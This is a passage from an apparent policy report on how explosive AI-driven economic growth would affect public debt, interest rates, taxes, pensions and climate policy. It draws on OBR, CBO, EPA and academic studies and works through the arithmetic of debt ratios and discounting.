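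All this happened over a growth rate one-tenth as high as the explosive threshold. A government that could put explosive growth into its own baseline could make almost any deficit look harmless, and voters would have no way to tell an honest forecast from a convenient one. That is a strong argument for leaving the baseline to an independent agency and keeping it cautious. But if forecasters came to think a boom was likely, a baseline kept low for fear of misuse would no longer be their central estimate.

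Politicians and investors can misuse an alternative scenario too. In CBO's test of productivity growth 0.5 percentage points above the baseline, debt is 113 percent of GDP in 2055, compared with 156 percent in the baseline. CBO doesn't attribute the faster growth to AI alone, but the Irish Times' 2025 column *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* calls it an "upbeat AI scenario". The column reports that Trump's economic team believes in the scenario, though the columnist remains doubtful.

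The OBR has a good way to limit this kind of misuse. In its higher-productivity scenario, debt is about 120 percent of GDP lower by 2075-76 than in the baseline, because spending doesn't rise with the economy. But the OBR also shows a version in which spending keeps pace with GDP, as it broadly has over the past 50 years, and most of the improvement disappears. An explosive-growth scenario could come with a similar warning.

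### When the question stops making sense

The Council of Economic Advisers leaves the world after full automation to further study, in part, it says, because that world would be "very different" from today's. Others could go further and argue that nobody should project pension costs for a world in which few people work and output doubles every two or three years. This argument is convincing for a baseline, because the results would depend almost entirely on guesses about who owned the machines and how governments responded.

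Official bodies publish some projections that they know can't continue. In the baseline of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), debt reaches about 300 percent of GDP by the 2070s and is still rising. The OBR publishes this path to show how much taxes or spending would have to change, and when. An explosive growth scenario could similarly show which parts of the budget would stop working first, even if its figures for later years meant very little.

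Many promises made before the change would also still be in force after it. The British government has sold bonds that mature in the 2060s, and people now paying into a pension expect to draw it for decades. If growth took off in 2040, the finance ministry would still need a budget for 2041. The objection is therefore much stronger for the fiftieth year of a projection than for the first few years of a boom.

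### Severe cases that official bodies do model

The OBR has modelled several events that it doesn't expect to happen in any given year. Its 2026 report refers back to a 2021 scenario in which investors lose confidence in British government debt, and earlier reports examine a large cyber-attack and global warming of 3 degrees. The 2026 report also includes the repeated shocks and a scenario in which the geopolitical situation forces Britain to spend more on defence than planned. Josephs told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that one of these scenarios brings defence spending closer to its Cold War average.

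Of these, a loss of investor confidence is the most similar to explosive growth. Nobody knows when either might start, feedback could accelerate either one, and both would have very large effects on the public finances. The OBR could analyse the loss of confidence without first deciding how likely it was, and the same approach seems reasonable for explosive growth.

Explosive growth is less well understood than the other risks, though. Investors have abandoned government bonds before, hackers have disrupted public services, and the climate is already warming. But no large economy has ever sustained growth of 30 percent a year, so forecasters would have to rely on models that disagree about almost everything important. An agency with time for only a few scenarios could reasonably put the other risks first. It could revise that choice as AI improved, and the same reasoning wouldn't apply to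 a milder boom, such as a return to Britain's post-war productivity growth.

Most official stress tests also examine bad outcomes, which makes sense for agencies whose job is to warn governments. This may partly explain why they omit explosive growth, which looks like good news for a finance ministry. But the OBR already warns that AI could shift income from wages to profits, which Britain taxes less heavily. Explosive growth could therefore count as a fiscal risk even under a strict reading of a watchdog's remit.

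The OBR usually publishes long-term projections one year and a closer study of particular risks the next. Josephs told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that the 2027 report might cover education spending or the cost of adapting to climate change. He added that the OBR was open to other ideas.

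## What explosive growth would do to public debt, taxes and pensions

Most public debt is a promise to pay fixed sums, so an economy that doubled every two or three years could outgrow it, depending mainly on interest rates and on how much public spending rose with the economy. Elon Musk has called AI and robotics "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis", Fortune (2026) reports. Economists who studied AI and public budgets in 2026 looked at much milder booms, so the claims below about growth of 30 percent a year are inferences, partly from their results and partly from theory and arithmetic.

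### How growth changes the debt ratio

The debt ratio changes from one year to the next according to

d(t+1) = d(t) × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

where d is debt divided by GDP, r is the average interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of GDP. Both rates must include inflation or both must exclude it. The primary deficit is spending other than interest, minus revenue, as a share of GDP.

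Suppose debt is 100 percent of GDP, the primary budget is balanced, the interest rate on the debt is 4 percent and GDP grows 30 percent a year. The debt ratio then falls by a fifth every year, to about 51 percent after three years. If the interest rate is also 30 percent, the ratio stays at 100 percent.

| Interest rate | Debt ratio after 3 years | Debt ratio after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% on all debt | 51% | 26% |
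| 4% on old bonds, 30% on new borrowing | 67% | 63% |
| 30% on all debt | 100% | 100% |
| 35% on all debt | 112% | 125% |

The second row assumes that a sixth of the old bonds mature each year and that the government replaces them at the new rate. The ratio levels off at 63 percent once all the old bonds have matured. A surprise boom would therefore bring a one-off gain, which would be larger for a government with longer-dated bonds.

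The government's gain would come at bondholders' expense. If investors could earn 30 percent elsewhere, the price of a ten-year bond paying 2 percent a year would fall from 100 to about 13. Banks, insurers and pension funds hold many such bonds, and a government might have to spend part of its gain on rescuing these institutions.

The effect of a primary deficit on debt also depends on how the interest rate compares with growth. In the OBR's baseline, the primary deficit grows to about 7 percent of GDP by 2075-76. With growth of 30 percent and interest at 4 percent, a government could run that deficit forever and its debt would settle at about 35 percent of GDP. If interest were also 30 percent, the same deficit would add 7 percentage points to the debt ratio every year.

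Economic growth above the interest rate isn't enough by itself to keep debt down. Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Putting US Fiscal Policy on a Sustainable Path*, calculate that the interest rate on US federal debt averaged 1.8 percentage points below GDP growth between 2008 and 2024. Yet the debt rose from 35 percent of GDP in 2007 to 98 percent in 2024, because primary deficits averaged 4.6 percent of GDP.

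For Britain, the OBR assumes that r minus g will settle at about half a point, slightly more than in its earlier projections. The long-run average outside the world wars is between zero and half a point, but interest rates were as much as 10 points above growth in the early 1930s and more than 10 points below it in the mid-1970s.

### Why interest rates would probably rise

People who lend money give up spending now in return for spending later. If they expect to be much richer later, an extra pound will be worth less to them then, so they will want more interest. The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, expresses this as

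r = p + hg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. The number p measures impatience, or how much less people value something simply because it comes later. The number h measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. If h is 1, someone who is twice as rich values an extra pound half as much.

With p at 1 percent and h at 1, growth of 1.5 percent gives an interest rate of 2.5 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives about 31 percent. Debt would then grow slightly faster than the economy. If h were 0.5, growth of 30 percent would give an interest rate of about 16 percent, and the economy would grow faster than the debt. Economists usually set h at 1 or higher, which makes that outcome less likely.

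Demand for investment would probably also push up the interest rates governments pay. In the earlier example of full automation, growth of 30 percent with a saving rate of 25 percent required annual output of 1.4 times the capital stock. If nearly all of that output went to the owners of capital, they would earn about 135 percent a year after depreciation, so few of them would lend to a government at 4 percent.

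Government bonds usually pay less than the Ramsey rule or the return on business capital would suggest, because they are safe and easy to sell. This discount might survive a boom, and might even grow if people found the boom frightening. But under the assumptions above, it would have to be more than 25 percentage points to hold the government's interest rate at 4 percent, far more than the gap between growth and US interest rates since 2008.

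Official forecasters disagree about how faster productivity growth affects interest rates, even when growth is ordinary. CBO assumes that rates rise by about as much as TFP growth does, while the OBR leaves them unchanged in its productivity scenarios. Dynan and colleagues find that this choice has a moderate effect over 30 years. With half a percentage point of extra TFP growth, US debt would be lower by 12 percent of GDP if interest rates stayed the same than if they rose. They also note that AI could attract foreign money, which would hold rates down, or require so much spending on computers and energy that rates would rise further.

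A country that missed the boom could be in the worst position. The OBR lists among the fiscal risks of AI that other countries might come to dominate AI infrastructure and draw capital away from the UK, which would raise British interest rates. If the interest rate on a country's debt rose to 10 percent while its economy grew by 2 percent a year, debt of 100 percent of GDP would reach about 213 percent ten years after the higher rate applied to all of it, even with a balanced primary budget.

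The damage would be similar if investors expected a boom that never came. If the interest rate stayed 2 points above the growth rate for a decade, debt of 100 percent of GDP would rise to roughly 122 percent, with no boom afterward to bring it down.

### What bond markets seem to expect

If interest rates rise with expected growth, long-term bond yields should show whether investors expect explosive growth. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023 and developed it in their paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They add that rates should also rise if investors fear that AI will kill everyone, since there would be little point in saving. In international data, they find that real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. Long-term real rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that investors expected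 neither explosive growth nor extinction in the next few decades.

More recent yields are higher but still look ordinary. British government bonds maturing between 2040 and 2065 paid about 2 percent a year after inflation in the first three months of 2026, according to the OBR. The Ramsey rule with p and h at 1 gives 2.5 percent for the growth in GDP per person that the OBR expects. The rise in yields since the pandemic isn't good evidence that investors expect a boom, because they may want more interest from governments that owe more.

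In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. There were few releases to study, though, and other news moved bond prices in the same weeks.

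One objection to such tests is that investors may be wrong about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish answer that anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing at today's low rates or betting against long-term bonds. But such a bet could lose money for many years before it paid off, and the gains would come when the investor was already rich and needed them least. Both problems make it less likely that a few well-informed people would correct the market.

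Another reply is that the Ramsey rule leaves out who gets the income, because it treats everyone as one person whose consumption grows with the economy. People who expect AI to take their jobs might save more, even if they expect total output to soar, and this would push interest rates down.

Low yields are also surprisingly weak evidence against a moderate probability of explosive growth. Suppose a bond pays one pound in 30 years, and there is some chance of a single decade of 30 percent annual growth before then, with 2 percent growth otherwise. After such a decade people would be about 11 times richer than without it, so with h at 1 the pound would be worth about one-eleventh as much to them. The table shows how much the chance of such a decade should raise the bond's annual yield if everyone shares in the gains.

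| Chance of an explosive decade within 30 years | Increase in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 2.0 points |
| 100% | 8.1 points |

An increase of 0.3 points would be too small to distinguish from the other influences on bond prices. Yields of about 2 percent are thus good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth by the 2050s, but investors could still see a one-in-ten chance of it, which is close to what a reader of Davidson's report might believe.

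### Studies of faster but ordinary growth

Dynan and colleagues add their AI scenarios to CBO's projection, in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056.

| Extra TFP growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in debt by 2056 | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to current income | 39% of GDP | 136% of GDP |
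| 0.5 points | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 49% of GDP | 126% of GDP |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from capital only | 49% of GDP | 126% of GDP |
| 1 point | The richest fifth, from work and capital | 94% of GDP | 81% of GDP |

A fifth case, in which AI also makes 2 percent of the workforce jobless, assumes that other workers make up the lost output, so its result is about the same as the second row's. It leaves out the cost of extra benefits for people who lose their jobs.

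In the first row, 30 of the 39 points come from spending that grows more slowly than income. Higher revenue contributes 2 points. The other 7 come from existing debt, which shrinks relative to a larger GDP even after higher interest payments.

Several rules limit spending. Pensions already being paid rise with prices, and fewer families qualify for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. CBO's method also ties the spending that Congress approves each year, which includes defence, research and transport, to inflation for the first decade. By 2056 it amounts to only 4.5 percent of GDP, compared with 6.1 percent in 2025.

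Congress has not behaved like this in the past. Defence spending has shown no downward trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other annually approved spending has shown none for six decades. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be "at least partly illusory", because politicians may again let spending rise with the economy or cut taxes to keep them from growing faster than incomes.

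Congress's tax and spending decisions could also offset most of this gain. *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* (Auerbach and Gale, 2026) estimates that debt would reach 211 percent of GDP in 2056, instead of 175 percent, if Congress extended temporary tax cuts and maintained government services. That 36-point difference is nearly as large as the benefit of thirty years of faster growth in the first row.

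In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) model what they call a once-in-a-generation productivity shock, which reduces the annual deficit from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent by 2036. Bove (2026) puts the saving at $2.2 trillion. But Harris and colleagues also add effects specific to AI, which offset more than half of the improvement. People live longer and draw pensions for more years, some workers leave the labour force and need support, and income shifts to less heavily taxed capital. Interest rates rise, and an AI arms race increases defence spending.

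GDP growth still has by far the largest effect on the deficit in the study's model, so the result is less reassuring for a sceptic of explosive growth than it looks. The offsets could grow more slowly than the economy in a much larger boom, and the study covers only ten years. Higher interest rates are the offset most likely to keep pace with growth.

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found a similar pattern when it put survey forecasts of AI's effects into a simple budget model. In its most optimistic scenario, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, debt levels off as a share of GDP, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). The benefit is smaller if many people lose their jobs and the government supports them. The lab's director, Martha Gimbel, told Fortune (2026) that AI is unlikely to be an unlimited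 source of free money.

Spending matters just as much in the OBR's higher-productivity scenario. Primary spending ends up about 5 percent of GDP lower than in the baseline, and the government needs less than half as much fiscal tightening to keep debt at 95 percent of GDP. Most of the improvement disappears if spending keeps pace with GDP. The small remaining gain depends on the OBR's assumption that interest rates don't respond to growth, and nearly all of it would disappear if they rose by as much as growth did.

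Under explosive growth, the budget would depend heavily on whether public spending rose with prices or with GDP. If spending started at 40 percent of GDP and rose only with prices, it would fall to about 3 percent after ten years of 30 percent growth, and almost any tax system would produce large surpluses. If it rose with GDP, growth alone would not improve the primary balance. British governments have kept spending at roughly 35 to 45 percent of GDP since the Second World War, outside crises, even as the economy grew severalfold. But that growth took decades, and a government that tried to expand its services by 30 percent a year might not find enough useful things to buy.

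The effect of explosive growth on health spending would depend on which jobs machines could do. The OBR projects that public health spending will rise from 8 to 13 percent of GDP, largely because productivity grows more slowly in hospitals than elsewhere. Without such extra cost pressures, it would rise only to about 9 percent, and total public debt would end at about 190 percent of GDP instead of 300. If machines could nurse patients and perform surgery as well as they could write software, much of the pressure on public budgets might disappear. If people still had to do that work while the rest of the economy boomed, hospitals might have to raise wages rapidly to keep their staff.

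### The tax base when machines do the work

Most rich countries tax wages more heavily than profits. In the explosive-growth models, machines do most of the work and their owners receive most of the income, so tax revenue could fall as a share of GDP.

The OBR estimates the size of this effect in a scenario without extra growth. Wages and salaries fall from 40 percent of British GDP in 2030-31 to 20 percent in 2075-76, and profits rise to match. The average tax rate is 46 percent on wages and 27 percent on profits, so moving 20 percent of GDP from wages to profits reduces revenue by 20 × (0.46 − 0.27), or 3.8 percent of GDP. Total taxes fall from about 38 to just under 35 percent of GDP. The OBR describes the scenario as highly stylised and places it near the upper end of what other researchers have considered. The OBR's baseline keeps the wage share constant, as it has been for about 40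 years.

If wages and salaries vanished, the same calculation would give a revenue loss of 7.6 percent of GDP and leave taxes at about 30 percent of GDP. That would be a crisis in an economy growing by 1.5 percent a year, but at 30 percent growth, tax revenue would return to its previous level in about ten months. A falling wage share would then be a serious problem only if spending also rose with GDP, or if the government couldn't collect the taxes it was owed.

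The extra income could be hard to tax. Dynan and colleagues estimate the US tax rate on AI-related capital income at only 15 percent, against an average of 25.9 percent on all income of the richest fifth. New equipment that earns just enough to justify the investment faces a rate of about 6 percent. Shareholders pay tax on gains only when they sell, and their heirs can avoid much of that tax. The low rate on capital income explains why debt falls no further in the third row of the table above than in the second, even though TFP growth is half a point higher. By 2056 the extra income is about a quarter of GDP, so taxing it at a rate 11 points lower reduces revenue by nearly 3 percent of GDP a year.

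The 15 percent estimate is rough because it assumes that half the income comes from new investments and half from existing assets and unusually high profits, and it includes a guess about tax evasion. Still, an explosive boom could be harder to tax than this one. If the capital stock doubled every two or three years, most machines would be new, and US law taxes ordinary returns on new equipment lightly.

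Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?* reports the Budget Lab's estimate that the extra revenue from rapid AI growth could be about half as large by 2030 in less favourable conditions. The article focuses mainly on the possibility that AI replaces workers and shifts income to capital. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) stresses that the lab's later modelling, which finds a limited benefit, assumes current tax policy. Congress could change that policy, and explosive growth would give it strong reasons to.

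Higher taxes on capital would discourage investment, and ordinary budget models understate the harm. In the standard models, less investment eventually lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Under full automation, it lowers the growth rate itself. In the example with output at 1.4 times the capital stock, cutting investment from 25 to 20 percent of output reduces growth from 30 to 23 percent a year. Some governments might accept slower growth, or even want it, but if owners could move their machines abroad, the lost growth would make these governments reluctant to raise taxes unless other countries did too.

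A tax on consumption would not fall on reinvested income. Dynan and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who predict that governments will rely more on such taxes as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. But capital owners who reinvest nearly all their income would pay little in the early years, when displaced workers might need the most help.

Governments could also own shares and so receive part of the profits directly. Companies would find these payments harder to avoid than taxes. But a government that borrowed to buy the shares would lose heavily if their prices already reflected a boom that never came.

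### Pensions linked to wages or to prices

A pension that rises with prices keeps its purchasing power, while one that rises with wages keeps its value relative to wages. The choice makes a large difference even in official projections. The British state pension follows a "triple lock", rising each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 percent. The OBR projects that its cost will rise from 5 to about 9 percent of GDP by 2075-76. It would cost about 7 percent if it followed earnings alone, and between 3 and 4 percent if it followed prices.

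Under explosive growth, the difference could become enormous within a decade, but only if wages grew too. The next table is inferred from the indexing rules and assumes ten years of 30 percent growth, 2 percent inflation, a constant number of pensioners and an initial pension cost of 5 percent of GDP. The pension starts at 100, and later values are adjusted for inflation.

| Pension rises with | If wages keep pace with output | If wages only keep pace with prices |
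|---|---|---|
| Prices | Pension of 100, costing 0.4% of GDP | Pension of 100, costing 0.4% of GDP |
| Average earnings | Pension of about 1,380, costing 5% of GDP | Pension of 100, costing 0.4% of GDP |
| The triple lock | Pension of about 1,380, costing 5% of GDP | Pension of 105, costing 0.4% of GDP |

The price-linked pension ends up costing very little, but if wages keep pace with output, pensioners' income relative to workers' falls to one-fourteenth of its former level. Few governments would leave the rule unchanged for that long. In the right-hand column, linking pensions to wages doesn't help, because the gains go to the owners of machines. Pensioners would benefit from the boom only if they owned shares or the government linked their pensions to GDP.

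Wages might also rise for some years and then fall, as in Korinek and Suh's model. The triple lock would stop the pension from falling with them. If the pension starts at 30 percent of the average wage, and real wages triple before falling back to their original level, the pension would end at 90 percent of the average wage or slightly more. People still in work would then have reason to object, even if the country as a whole could easily afford the pension.

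American Social Security adjusts a new retiree's benefit for wage growth during their career, then raises it only with prices. At the growth rates CBO projects, people who retire a few years apart receive similar pensions. If wages grew by 30 percent a year, each year's new retirees would eventually start with pensions about 30 percent higher in real terms than the previous year's. People who retired just before the boom would quickly fall behind later retirees.

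US Social Security gets its main income from a tax on wages, and its benefits for new retirees also depend on wages. If the gains from explosive growth went entirely to the owners of capital, the programme would have much the same shortfall it faces today, or a larger one if many people lost their jobs or lived longer. Congress could cover the gap with a tiny fraction of the new income, but it would first have to pass a law to tax that income or draw on other revenue.

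## What explosive growth would do to climate projections and policy

An economy that could outgrow its debts could also afford sea walls, clean energy and perhaps the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. But it might use far more energy, and it would have more to lose from warming. Hardly anyone has modelled these effects together.

| Effect of explosive growth | Case for cutting emissions now |
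|---|---|
| People use more energy, so emissions may rise | Stronger, because an extra tonne does more harm on a hotter planet |
| Clean technology improves faster | Weaker, because later cuts cost less |
| People own more that warming can damage | Stronger |
| People can afford better protection | Weaker |
| Future people are richer, so losing a dollar hurts them less | Weaker |

### Energy and emissions

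If output grew by 30 percent a year while carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of output kept falling by their recent 1.7 percent a year, annual emissions would rise nearly 12-fold in a decade. Starting from about 40 billion tonnes a year, the world would emit almost 2,000 billion tonnes in those ten years. Welch projects about 4,200 billion tonnes for the whole period to 2100 if population, income and technology follow their past trends.

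Fossil fuel use probably couldn't grow that fast, because companies would have to open mines and gas fields at an enormous pace. But even to keep carbon dioxide emissions flat, emissions per dollar of output would have to fall by 23 percent a year, or 93 percent over a decade.

If the capital stock grew as fast as output during explosive growth, more than 90 percent of the machines, buildings and power stations in use after ten years would have been built since the boom began. Old equipment, which slows emission cuts today, would hardly matter. If solar panels and batteries were the quickest source of energy to build, emissions could fall even as output grew explosively. If firms in a hurry bought gas turbines instead, emissions could rise very quickly, though a richer world could also afford to replace the turbines sooner.

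Explosive growth could, if it lasted long enough, warm the planet even without carbon dioxide emissions, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. That heat now amounts to about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, too little to affect the global climate much. After 20 years of 30 percent annual economic growth with the same energy use per dollar, it would exceed 7 watts, not far below the 8.5 watts that greenhouse gases trap in SSP5-8.5. Solar panels would add much less heat than nuclear plants, since they mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Better efficiency would also delay the warming.

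### What a future loss is worth today

Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted now causes one dollar of damage in 50 years. Under the Ramsey rule, which ties the discount rate to growth, preventing that damage is worth less today if people will be richer by then. With pure time preference (p) at 1 percent, h at 1 and income per person growing by 1.5 percent a year, it is worth

1 / (1.01^50 × 1.015^50) = 0.29 dollars

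If income grows by 30 percent a year in ten of the 50 years, people end up about 12 times richer than they would have been, and the value falls to about 2.4 cents.

But people who are 12 times richer may also have 12 times as much to lose. If damage rises in proportion to income, the loss is about 12 dollars instead of one, so the two effects cancel and preventing the loss is again worth 29 cents.

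More generally, suppose the boom makes people m times richer, and damage rises by e percent when income rises by 1 percent. The boom then multiplies today's value of preventing the damage by m^(e − h), which strengthens the case for cutting emissions if e is greater than h and weakens it if e is smaller.

| Damage in year 50 | Value today if h = 1 | Value today if h = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No boom: $1 | 29 cents | 20 cents |
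| Boom, damage doesn't respond to income (e = 0): $1 | 2.4 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Boom, e = 0.5: $3.40 | 8 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Boom, e = 1: $12 | 29 cents | 6 cents |
| Boom, e = 1.5: $41 | about $1 | 20 cents |

The value of e depends on the kind of damage. Floods destroy more when people own more, so property damage might rise roughly in line with income. Crop losses probably rise more slowly, because people who are 12 times richer don't eat 12 times as much. Deaths from heat could fall as more people bought air conditioning, although people would also pay more to prevent each death. The value people place on coral reefs might rise faster than income, because reefs can't be manufactured.

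The calculation also assumes that the people who suffer the damage share in the boom. If the owners of machines kept nearly all the gains, a farmer's income might still grow by only 1.5 percent a year. Preventing a future one-dollar loss to that farmer would then be worth 29 cents today, the same as without the boom.

### AI in climate models

Very few studies have put transformative AI into an integrated assessment model, and no published climate scenario appears to include growth anywhere near 30 percent a year. The World Economic Forum's *What is AI's role in the climate transition* (2025) says that robust studies of AI's potential effect on growth and emissions "remain limited".

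A larger literature covers data centres' electricity use and the emissions that particular AI applications could save. For example, *Green and intelligent* (2025) compares the extra emissions from data centres with possible savings in power, food and transport. Such studies are useful for planning power grids, but they contain little about what would happen if AI made the whole economy grow faster. Data centres' emissions also start from a small base, with estimates for around 2020 ranging from 38 to 330 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, less than 1 percent of world emissions.

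*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) models the whole economy. It adds an AI sector to DICE, William Nordhaus's climate-economy model. In this version, AI speeds up productivity growth and raises capital's share of income. It also makes other production cleaner and helps people adapt to climate change, for instance through better flood warnings.

The comparison is between AI that resembles earlier information technology and AI that resembles an industrial revolution. Carbon prices in the table are in 2019 dollars per tonne.

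| | No AI effect | Like information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 with weak climate policy | 62 billion tonnes | 76 billion tonnes | 111 billion tonnes |
| Warming by 2100 with weak climate policy | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Optimal carbon price in 2025 | $69 | $53 | $36 |
| Optimal carbon price in 2100 | $356 | $291 | $557 |
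| Carbon price in 2025 if warming must stay below 2°C | $105 | $98 | $171 |

The optimal carbon price is the one that makes people best off over time, after counting both climate damage and the cost of cutting emissions. In the fastest case, it starts at about half the level without AI and ends more than 50 percent higher. The starting price is probably low because, as in the example above, people later in the century are much richer and better protected.

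However, this result assumes that governments adopt much stricter policies later and reach net-zero emissions by 2100. If policy stays weak, faster growth raises the damage from a tonne emitted in 2025 from $84 to $105. If governments commit to keeping warming below 2°C, faster growth raises the carbon price they need today by more than 60 percent, because there are more emissions to avoid. Even within one model, the effect of growth on today's policy depends on the goal and on what later governments do.

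Ye and colleagues also varied five assumptions within each growth path, and the estimate of climate damage made the most difference. In the fastest case, the optimal carbon price for 2025 ranges from $19 to $313 across their alternative damage estimates, but only from $29 to $76 across different views on discounting. They regard the growth path itself as a deeper source of uncertainty about future warming.

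In the fastest-growth case, climate costs cancel about a quarter of AI's benefits if climate policy stays weak and about 1 percent under the optimal carbon price, so people are much better off with AI either way. But with slower growth, weak policy and the highest damage estimate, climate costs slightly exceed the benefits.

The study calls its fastest case explosive, but its growth rate of 4.1 percent is only about a seventh of the usual threshold. The model leaves out the automation feedback because people still supply the labour. Computing causes about two-thirds of the extra emissions in this case, before counting the emissions cuts from AI. That share depends on the assumption that AI equipment pollutes more than other capital, and it could shrink a lot if data centres ran on clean power.

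### How EPA tied discounting to growth

The US government similarly tied the discount rate to economic growth in its last full estimate of the social cost of carbon. From 2010, a group of federal agencies had discounted future damage at fixed rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent a year. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced these with rates that vary with growth.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took many possible futures from the Resources for the Future projections. For each one, it subtracted climate damage from income, calculated consumption growth and applied the Ramsey rule. It then averaged the discounted damage across all the futures. EPA chose p and h so that the discount rate would average 1.5, 2 or 2.5 percent over the first decade, in line with returns on government bonds. The best-known result was $190 per ton.

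Averaging in this order gives more weight to damage in slow-growth futures, where people are poorest. In a few of EPA's simulations, consumption shrinks and the discount rate is negative, so future damage counts for more than the same damage today.

A small chance of explosive growth makes little difference to the present value of future climate damage. Suppose the explosive decade in the example has a 10 percent chance. One dollar of damage that doesn't change with income is then worth 0.9 × 29 + 0.1 × 2.4, or about 26 cents today, only 9 percent less than with no chance of a boom. Averaging income over the two paths before discounting would give about 14 cents, which greatly exaggerates the boom's effect.

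EPA's method could therefore handle explosive growth, but the projections it used cap growth far below that level. Some critics wanted EPA to assume faster growth and discount more heavily. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, asked for higher growth assumptions and near-term discount rates of 3 to 5 percent. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, prefers 7 percent, the long-run return on American shares. At that rate, a dollar of damage in 50 years is worth 3.4 cents, compared with 2.4 cents on the path with an explosive decade. A 7 percent rate thus discounts fixed damage almost as heavily as a certain boom would, although its supporters justify it by the return on investment, not by a forecast of explosive growth.

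### Where US policy stands now

Federal agencies had used such estimates since 2008, but President Trump disbanded the group responsible for them in January 2025. That May, Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House regulatory office, wrote in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* that the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate and that agencies will need to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. In any remaining cases, he instructed them to follow guidance from 2003, which recommends discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, and to count only harm within the United States unless the law requires more. Chemnick (2025) reports in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that Clark's instructions revoked the $190 figure.

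Clark argues that the uncertainties, including those about economic growth, new technology and discount rates, are too great for a dollar estimate to be useful. He is right that these matter a great deal, since reasonable-looking assumptions in the example above give values from half a cent to a dollar. But none of them gives zero, which is the value an agency in effect assigns to climate damage when it leaves that damage out of a cost-benefit comparison.

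The administration is also repealing emissions rules. In February 2026, EPA repealed its endangerment finding, the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing the vehicle standards will cost Americans more than $700 billion over about 25 years, while EPA expects it to save them money. EPA has also partly repealed its carbon limits for power plants (GAO, *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, 1 October 2026). Later in October, the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). EPA apparently prepared its 2023 estimates to support that methane rule.

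### Does a possible boom make climate policy less urgent?

The case for waiting is that a much richer world could more easily afford to deal with warming. Suppose it cost $200 to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air. Removing 40 billion tonnes a year would cost $8 trillion, or about 8 percent of world output today. After a decade of 30 percent annual growth, it would cost about 0.6 percent of world output.

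*Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, a forum post, compares early estimates of when people would feel the effects of tipping points with forecasts of when AGI will arrive, which have a median of 2033. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, keeps changing by itself. The post argues that AGI will probably come first and suggests that climate campaigners put a little more effort into measures that help soon, such as cleaner air and cooling centres.

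The author also raises several objections. AGI might arrive late, governments might restrict it, or it might do less for the economy than people expect. The forecasts in the post give a 25 percent chance that AGI comes after 2045. The author speculates that the Atlantic current that warms Europe could collapse between 2037 and 2055, so it is far from certain which would come first.

A boom that came after the damage occurred would not reduce the damage's present value. With p at 1 percent and h at 1, a fixed dollar of damage in year 30 is worth about 4 cents today if a decade of explosive growth has happened by then, and 47 cents if it hasn't. Someone who saw a 50 percent chance of a boom before year 30 should still value preventing that damage at more than half of what it would be worth without a boom.

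Some losses are also irreversible, however rich people become. The world can cross a tipping point long before anyone feels the effects, and removing carbon dioxide afterwards may not undo the change. The West Antarctic ice sheet could begin an unstoppable retreat fairly soon but take centuries to melt. The post quotes an IPCC finding that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent with 1.5°C of warming and by more than 99 percent with 2°C. A boom could cause some of these losses if it raised emissions before it made clean energy cheap.

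A government that was confident of a boom might try to postpone warming by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which the post describes as cheap and almost certain to cool the planet. But the particles don't last, so someone would have to keep replacing them until the excess carbon dioxide was gone. If the boom never came, that could take many decades, and if a war or economic collapse interrupted the spraying, the postponed warming would return within years.

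## Planning when growth paths differ this widely

Governments have to make decisions about pensions, power lines and schooling, as well as climate policy, before they know whether a boom is coming. These decisions last for decades, and the best choice can differ a great deal between steady and explosive growth.

### Why the average can mislead

Suppose output grows by 1.5 percent a year until 2100, with a 5 percent chance that it grows by 30 percent a year for ten of those years instead. In 2100, output is 3 times its 2026 level without the explosive decade and about 36 times with it. The median outcome is 3 times the 2026 level, but the mean is about 4.6 times.

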